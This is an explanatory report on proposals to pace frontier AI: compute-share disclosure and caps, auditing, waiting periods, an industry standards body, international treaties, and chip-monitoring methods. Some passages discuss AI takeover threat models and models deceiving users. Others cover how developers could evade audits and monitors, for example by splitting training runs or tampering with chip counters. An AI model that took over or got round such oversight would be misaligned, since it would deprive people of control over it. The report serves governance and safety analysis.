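A record of what chips ran can show how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable, although it cannot settle what counts as harm. Outsiders seldom see how much compute companies use this way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that developers publish this figure regularly, let outside auditors check it, and then devote less of their compute to this work. The purpose is pacing, which means deliberately delaying when companies develop AI of a given capability.

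AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that policymakers might adopt a flawed version if it stayed undefined.

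### From a log of jobs to a published share

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would produce the figure. It would first log every job its chips run. For a research job, the log would record the owner, chip type, hours used, code and data. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will later be used for training. It would include the conversation itself only if the company had not promised to delete it.

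The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. For example, an experiment that runs on 10,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for a day uses 240,000 chip-hours. Each chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the experiment uses about 552,000 H100-equivalent hours. Some chips are relatively better at running models than at training them, so a company that trains on one type and serves customers on another could report quite different shares depending on the conversion ratio.

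Next, AI systems and staff would sort the jobs by use. Capabilities research would include any internal use of models that helps with experiments, data generation or training. The other categories would be serving customers, filters that check for misuse, research that does little to advance capabilities, and idle chips.

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The fuller version that Dean and Larsen (2026) posted on the proposal's own website also asks for the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research. A random draw would pick these projects, with larger ones more likely to come up. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged under capabilities, the chance that at least one of 30 draws would hit it is

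1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%. A reader would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must check both that the compute it can see was used as the company says and that the company is not using other compute the auditor can't see. A company could evade either check, sometimes without lying, since managers under a cap have a reason to choose labels that keep them within it.

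Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial filings as soon as possible. California's fines are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but a company that misleads investors can face claims for their losses. Directors who might have to defend the figures in court would probably want to check them before publication.

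### What the example would move

Disclosure alone doesn't change how a company uses its chips, so the proposal would also cap capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap with two hypothetical allocations. The table shows both for a company with one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

| Use | Before | Chips | After | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
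| Capabilities research | 64% | 640,000 | 19% | 190,000 |
| Serving customers, where the text later feeds training | 2% | 20,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 190,000 | 51% | 510,000 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 40,000 | 11% | 110,000 |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 40,000 | 11% | 110,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 | 7% | 70,000 |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. This frees 460,000 chips, of which 320,000 go to customers, 70,000 to safety research and 70,000 to misuse filters.

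Safety's share of research compute rises from about 6% to 37%. The starting point is realistic, since Anthropic reported 6% for one week in July. Sending most of the freed chips to customers makes the plan easier for a company to accept, because customers pay for them. However, they might not pay today's prices for more than twice as much compute.

The company would still have 200,000 chips for capabilities work, twice the original block in Memphis. At 40% of top speed, those chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, so the cap would not keep the company below the threshold in California's law. A cap set as a share of the company's chips also loosens as it buys more. If its number of chips tripled in a year, as the industry's did in 2025, 20% would be 600,000 chips, nearly as many as it used for capabilities work before the cap.

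### How much time a cap might buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates very sharply.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A 15% cap would cut the example company's chips for capabilities work from 660,000 to 150,000. If its stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would have 660,000 for that work again after about 16 months. This calculation leaves out progress in algorithms, which would also slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

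The one-year estimate depends heavily on when the cap starts. Congress is very unlikely to pass a law by January, so only a voluntary cap could begin on time. The estimate also depends on how close the explosion is. In August, the group's members gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

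Lifland explains that the group would limit research as well as training runs because a company that postpones a run but keeps experimenting accumulates better algorithms that it has not yet used. Progress may then jump when the run starts, and other countries could steal the algorithms in the meantime. The group expected little from Anthropic's own six-week delay for the same reason.

A cap can be enforced only as precisely as audits can measure compute use. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even under a cap. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, an audit of one million chips could not verify how 60,000 of them were used, and a company that reported using 15% of its compute might really be using 21%.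 The 6% is a projection, and a trial audit at a real developer would be much better evidence.

### Safety research that also makes models better

Much safety research also helps companies build better products. For example, a safety team that looks inside a model to find out why it sometimes deceives its users might also learn why it loses track of long tasks. The people best placed to judge how large these side effects are work for the company.

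Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer counting too much to counting too little. They argue that a useful definition must slow progress when a company obeys it, still work if the company tries to relabel its activities, and let reasonable experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but it would leave no compute outside the cap for safety research or customers. They therefore exclude some narrowly defined safety work and product development, and ignore activities that use little compute.

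A broad definition discourages mixed research. If the team's experiment counts towards the cap, it competes for the 200,000 chips with projects meant to produce the next model, so managers may prefer safety work that teaches them nothing useful.

In August the AI Futures Project had tried to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. It suggested that developers use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they must publish. A company could use that 25% for capabilities research, but it would have to pay for the chips and share the results with its competitors. The group assumed that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as adding another 5% of compute to the 5% left for capabilities research.

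Publication could also steer the research toward systems that matter less, because a company would not want to run published experiments on the code behind its best models. The group proposed starting with a minimum of 5%, allowing some redactions that auditors approve, and raising the minimum if the arrangement worked. Trying this seems better than arguing over definitions, because even if the entire 5% went to capabilities research, a company would be no less safe than it is now.

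### Amodei's evaluators and speed limit

Dario Amodei also wants to slow AI down, but mostly by other means. He writes in his September essay that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have used the extra time to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A 15% cap might provide one year, the low end of that range.

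The outside evaluators he wants placed in each developer would come from groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. People with that kind of access could also audit compute logs, and the AI Futures Project's August plan relied on auditors who had it.

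In November, Amodei proposed that Congress make such access compulsory, along with risk assessments and outside testing. His proposal would let the government block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes and supports these passages. Amodei would also keep companies' existing liability for harm and let states go further than the federal law in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of both positions but is less convinced by the belief behind the plan, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small.

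Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent the extreme case of AI improving itself, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what they do. He does not object to developers using models for small jobs such as filtering data, as they have long done. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

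The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure. The estimates come from the same forecasters but refer to slightly different milestones.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to AI that automates AI research, 4 weeks to AI that automates nearly all office work |
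| 60–90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The group favours a slowdown and no outsider has tested its model against events, so the order of the measures is more informative than the dates. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect later. A waiting period also needs compute disclosure, since an auditor who can't see all of a company's chips can't tell whether some of them are running the new model.

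The sharper disagreement is over when to slow down. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match, whereas a compute cap applies whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares Amodei's kind of rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure from companies, and might approve dangerous work.

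In August, though, the AI Futures Project itself had called a limit based on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system. It argued that a fixed share of compute gains most of its time early, when models are weaker, although the time would be worth more later. A cap can still be the better rule until there are assessors competent to apply a risk-based one. Even Lifland, who would let the government block models despite the "many huge problems" with this, accepts that doing so unavoidably involves contested judgements.

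### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have meanwhile been planning a body of their own. The idea goes back to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on one.

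A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead with their own AI standards body without government oversight. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch the body, called the Standards Authority, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified.

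None of the reported tasks concerns how developers divide their compute. Certifying auditors could still matter a lot, because someone will have to decide who is qualified to check compute disclosures. If the authority made that decision, the companies being audited would control the body that approves their auditors.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and the model for the plan, can fine firms that break its rules or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, must approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. By contrast, a developer that disliked a Standards Authority ruling could presumably leave the Authority.

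Critics have mainly objected to the lack of a regulator. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Austin raised the same objection, and Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

By contrast, Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work* that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. His worry about White House control is reasonable, given how President Trump has spoken about his powers over the companies. But a body that the largest developers set up, though independent of the president, is not independent of those developers.

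American constitutional law may support the critics. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by Kevin Frazier, who thinks the government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced models and asks whether it could lawfully delegate the job to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because private bodies may not use government power without supervision. A purely voluntary body avoids this problem only because it has no government power.

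In December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange supervised by the SEC, asked the agency to approve AI safety standards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards include an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' policies and safeguards. An exchange could in principle add compute shares to such reports. However, its rules bind only companies that choose to list there, and a developer that found them too strict could list elsewhere.

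### Secrecy, lost benefits and rivals abroad

Companies could object that compute shares reveal their strategy. A competitor who saw a developer's research share jump from 50% to 70% might guess that a new model was coming. Lifland answers that publication is desirable but not essential, because an auditor can enforce a cap without publishing the figures. This would keep the figures secret, but the public would have to trust the auditor. A better compromise is to publish broad categories a few months late and show the auditor everything immediately. Anthropic has already published some of its figures, which suggests that limited disclosure isn't ruinous.

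Developing better models more slowly would also harm some people. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for disease, and it would move resources away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold of serious risk. Some of the freed compute would then go to running models and developing applications, much as in the cap's example. With 320,000 more chips, customers could use today's models for far more medical research, but they would wait longer for a model that could find a cure today's models can't.

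A developer might also make AI safer without cutting capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, if full-speed development carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, taking the compute from customers, most of it early on, would reduce the risk to 51%. A 25% risk would fall to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

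Gan's result challenges a cap that gives customers most of the freed chips, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the regulator cannot delay any capability past a deadline, whereas the AI Futures Project wants a long delay. The second is that more safety compute produces useful knowledge at a known rate, but nobody has measured that rate. The result is still a good reason to raise safety's share of compute now, while people debate the cap.

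The most common objection is that China would overtake American companies that slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, compute can run AI researchers as well as experiments, so a country with far more of it can slow down and still catch up quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of where compute has gone since 2022 implies a ratio closer to seven to one, which would weaken the argument only slightly, though large chip sales to China would weaken it more.

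In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead in capabilities was only 4 to 8 months. But it also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. A cap is milder than a stop, so on these estimates the United States could probably keep one in place for a year without losing its lead. Racing might not preserve the lead anyway, because developers' security is too weak to keep a determined government from stealing what they build. Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years, for which the United States would probably need an agreement with China and a way for each country to check the other's compliance.

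### Auditors who depend on the company

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace an auditor who asks awkward questions. Karpf saw the same weakness in evaluators whom a company invites in.

Accounting offers a partial remedy. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and a compulsory levy pays for it. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that a public agency would use to hire compute auditors, so that no company chose its own. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government certify independent auditors, as it does with the organisations that inspect ships. It also suggests using AI systems to read the logs, because an auditor can erase the systems' memory afterwards to protect trade secrets. The auditor should not use a system supplied by the company it is auditing.

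Auditors could still leave to take jobs with developers. A waiting period before such moves would help, as would paying auditors well. Employees who expose false figures would also need legal protection.

### Who would set the cap

An auditor can determine whether a company used 14% or 16% of its compute for capabilities research, but not whether 15% is the right limit. Among the AI Futures Project's own examples, the August plan left 5% for capabilities, Lifland mentioned 10%, the one-year estimate assumes 15%, and the illustration shows 20%. For a company with a million chips, these limits would allow between 50,000 and 200,000 chips for capabilities research.

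The choice depends partly on forecasts and partly on how much risk people will accept. In August the group gave an example in which each of three companies could run about a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The group called this 42% risk enormously high and offered it only because going at full speed might be worse. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Technical experts can estimate such risks, but their expertise doesn't settle whether 42% is acceptable.

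A company that sets its own cap can raise it when a competitor pulls ahead. The Standards Authority could set a common cap, but its founders would be agreeing among themselves to limit output, which could bring an antitrust suit. They might also choose a number that suited companies already in the lead. Congress could write a cap into law, but it might take years to correct a wrong number. Officials could not rely on polls to set the number either. In one that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, but that result is no help in choosing between a cap of 10% and one of 20%.

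The most defensible arrangement is for Congress to set a maximum share and let an agency lower it. The agency would have to publish its reasons and hear objections, and companies could appeal to a court. Amodei asks for a similarly defined process before the government blocks a model. Officials also have less room to punish a company they dislike if the same percentage applies to every large developer than if they judge each model separately. The AI Futures Project counts this among the main advantages of compute rules. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but it is easier to prove that a number is false than that an official's judgement was biased.

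Verified disclosure helps most with the third of the five questions, because a forum would know how a company divided its compute. No board report, prospectus or safety law now reliably shows this. A signed report would also identify who must explain the division. Under a voluntary scheme, though, the public could only read the figures and complain. With a legal cap, a regulator could demand reasons and impose a fine, or stop the research if a fine was too small to matter. The regulator would still act only for its own country's voters, even though people anywhere could read the figures.

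## International bodies for licensing, limiting or owning compute

A cap on compute in one country doesn't limit developers elsewhere. An international body could in principle restrain developers everywhere and answer to people in more than one country, but none yet has any power over AI chips. Some proposals would create a body that limits how much compute anyone may use and sends inspectors to check. Others would have several governments jointly own the largest data centres and train the most capable models there.

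### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

1. Each country regulates training runs above a compute threshold. Developers would at first only report such runs. Later they would need a risk assessment, audits of their data centres and permission to release the model.
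2. An International AI Agency sets common standards for these national rules, monitors whether countries follow them and helps more of the world benefit from AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
3. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement refuse to export large numbers of the best chips to countries that fail the agency's checks. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons.
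4. The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models in a joint project.

Only the joint project would own compute. The other three institutions would limit what countries and companies do with theirs.

Access to chips is the main reward for joining. If Brazil wanted to import 50,000 chips, for example, it would have to pass a law on large training runs and let the agency check its data centres. If Brazil later let a developer train a model in secret, the exporting countries would stop the next shipment. Brazil could keep the chips it already had, but Belfield expects chips to become outdated within years or even months. That may overstate the pressure to comply, since companies still rent older chips when compute is scarce.

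Only a few countries would have to agree to withhold chips. Many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each nuclear-related product under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Offering chips as a reward for joining works only if countries that stay out cannot get them otherwise. But American officials have since licensed large chip sales to China without requiring it to regulate its own developers. Belfield thought the agency would probably start without China anyway, because of mutual hostility, the export controls and the fear of espionage. An agency without China could align the rules of American allies, but not assure an American developer that Chinese competitors were also slowing down.

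### A treaty to limit training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, have drafted a much stricter scheme that includes China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft sets numerical limits, which Scher and colleagues call best guesses.

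| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

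The draft's ban on new models starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. At 40% of top speed, the original 100,000 chips in Memphis would reach the draft's threshold in about seven hours. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years, so the draft does not cover smaller groups of chips.

Companies could keep their data centres and go on running existing models. Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared facilities, and would update its register of chips every 90 days. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

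Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would make a fixed compute limit less effective. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The draft's focus on training is already dated. It was chosen because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, according to Amodei, newer models were speeding up that research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check how companies were using existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

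Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Either could also veto the technical body that does the daily work. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft relies instead on whistleblowers and on each side's spies and satellites.

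After a breach, the council could call for sanctions or require a country to give up chips. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, and the council would review the attack afterwards. But if the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself. A nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed might also retaliate despite its promise.

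Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their proposed agreement, and that it would deprive the world of useful AI and the United States of its lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or expects researchers to solve the problem in time, has little reason to accept a halt that could last decades. Such a person might still support the staged version in the paper's appendix, which begins with transparency and confidence-building.

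### How the four precedents work

The two nuclear precedents are models for limiting compute. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, are models for owning it.

| Body | Who votes | What inspectors may see | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | One vote per country, both in the yearly conference of all members and on the 35-member board that oversees inspections | Nuclear material, records and equipment; under an extra agreement, undeclared sites at short notice | The board reports the country to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto |
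| NPT | Members meet every five years and try to reach consensus | The treaty has no inspectors and relies on the IAEA, which must inspect members without nuclear weapons | No automatic penalty; a country can leave on three months' notice |
| CERN | One vote per member state, whatever it pays | No inspectors | Two-thirds of the members can expel a state |
| Intelsat in its early years | Votes in proportion to use of the satellites | No inspectors, but members could see technical information | A member that did not pay could lose its rights |

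The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, but it cannot punish anyone itself. In 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors visit two suspect sites, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb three years later. The system has still had some success, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

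Inspectors would find chips harder to control than uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not a chip, and that a thief can copy a trained model. The compute needed for a dangerous model also falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms, stays fairly steady because it depends on physics. Setting up inspections takes time too, and by Belfield's count the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its standard rules for them.

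### Governments as owners

CERN began because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments paid for them together. Belfield expected the same to happen with AI. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than almost any company could afford. Sharing the cost now looks like a weaker reason for a joint project, because Anthropic alone has made commitments on that scale, though it still has to earn most of the money.

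CERN is also a poor guide to sharing the results. It publishes its research and does no military work, but governments that had trained a model useful for cyberattacks would want to keep it secret. Belfield therefore prefers the F-35 fighter programme as an example. The United States leads it, and allies get access partly according to what they pay. He expects the American government to make the decisions and consult its partners. The partners' main power would be to leave and withhold what they supply, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

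Under Belfield's plan, chip makers would eventually sell their newest products first, or only, to the joint project. Private developers would join it or build on its models. He judges that such a project would be more legitimate, safer and more resistant to misuse than private companies or a purely American project, but less feasible than either.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a precedent that gave junior partners more formal protection. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested money and paid for what they used, and in return got satellite service, a share of the profits and technical information.

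The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5% under the first agreement. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then pass these decisions without European votes but still needed votes from other allies. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

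Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. All members would ban frontier training outside the project.

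The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States might reach two-thirds alone, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought their whole 23% and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly over two-thirds, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it.

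Half the data centres would be on American soil. To discourage an American government from seizing them, the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut them down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it.

Intelsat needed foreign partners because its satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries. An AI developer doesn't need partners for this reason, since it can serve foreign customers over the internet. Allies have another kind of leverage today, because the United States depends on them more for chips than it did for satellites. But what the United States gave up in 1973 was its majority in a communications network. A government that led in AGI would have much more to lose by giving up control, and more power to refuse.

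### What inspectors could check today

Whether governments limit compute or own it together, they will want to know what everyone else is using chips for. Ansari reviewed published work on 20 ways to monitor or control chips and sorted them by readiness. The main ones are below.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, customs data and visits by inspectors |
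| Needs more engineering | A register of chips, and software that checks where a chip is |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches inside chips |
| Only an idea | Chips that start a large training run only if several governments approve |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai cannot answer a server in Frankfurt as quickly as a chip in Paris can. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

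Software can tell training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperating cloud data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to fool it. A developer might also split a training run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that training the open language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory look like 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, runs just under 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

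A treaty between rivals would need counters on the chips and proof of how developers had trained their models, which are among the least mature verification methods. An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Ansari estimates a total of six to eight years or more, so they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest.

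By then it may be too late to require new chip features, because governments can insist on them only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that period ends between 2032 and 2036. Very strict export controls could shorten it by pushing a rival to build its own chip industry.

Countries could start sooner if they accepted inspectors in their data centres. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model because training needs far more traffic between chips. New methods that train over ordinary internet connections will make the cables less effective, but inspectors could still see who had installed what. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be perfect, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later, as it does with IAEA seals.

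### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments are discussing much weaker commitments. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but Britain has not proposed a limit on compute.

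The G20, a group of large economies, decides by consensus and has no inspectors or court, so a government that broke a G20 compact would face little more than criticism. But the group includes both the United States and China, along with countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia that mostly buy AI chips from abroad. If its members agreed on what developers must disclose, an agency created later could check whether developers were complying.

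American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two governments have mostly treated compute as a trade and security dispute centred on American export controls. The MIRI draft would require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres containing chips that it refuses to sell to China.

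The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and governments meet once a year in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can inspect data centres or issue binding orders. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

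### The objection of states without chips

A Secure Chips Agreement would offer countries with little compute a deal similar to the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to get them. Many governments resent that division, and Belfield expects the agreement to attract the same complaint, for instance from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want to import many chips. Off-switches would make the resentment worse, because a foreign government could disable the chips that a country's hospitals and banks relied on.

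Supporters reply that these countries have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone, and would get something in return for their consent. Belfield's agency would help them use AI, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power. Forethought would distribute half of its 10% equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified and the project were worth $1 trillion, Kenya would get a share worth about $600 million. But it would not get a seat on the board, which would be limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

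Designers have suggested that using the off-switches should require approval from a majority of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details. The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in that the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, though only those two countries could change the limits.

### The fear of a global monopoly

A single project could hold more power than any company does now. Belfield says it might reduce the number of frontier developers from perhaps four to one, and Forethought lists abuse of power, bureaucracy and less innovation among the drawbacks. If the only developer made a serious mistake, no competitor would be working on an alternative.

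Forethought replies that a monopoly could pause at a dangerous moment without fear that a rival would overtake it, and that several governments would restrain one another. Scher and colleagues add that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. These are good arguments against the status quo, but they make a stronger case for a body that limits compute than for one that owns it, because inspectors can enforce a limit without having a dangerous model of their own.

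An international body that owned compute would also have to get ahead of its rivals before it could slow down. Forethought proposes giving the project a clear lead through training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If the partners then failed to agree on a pause, or a rival stole the model, the world would have less time to prepare for the dangers of AGI.

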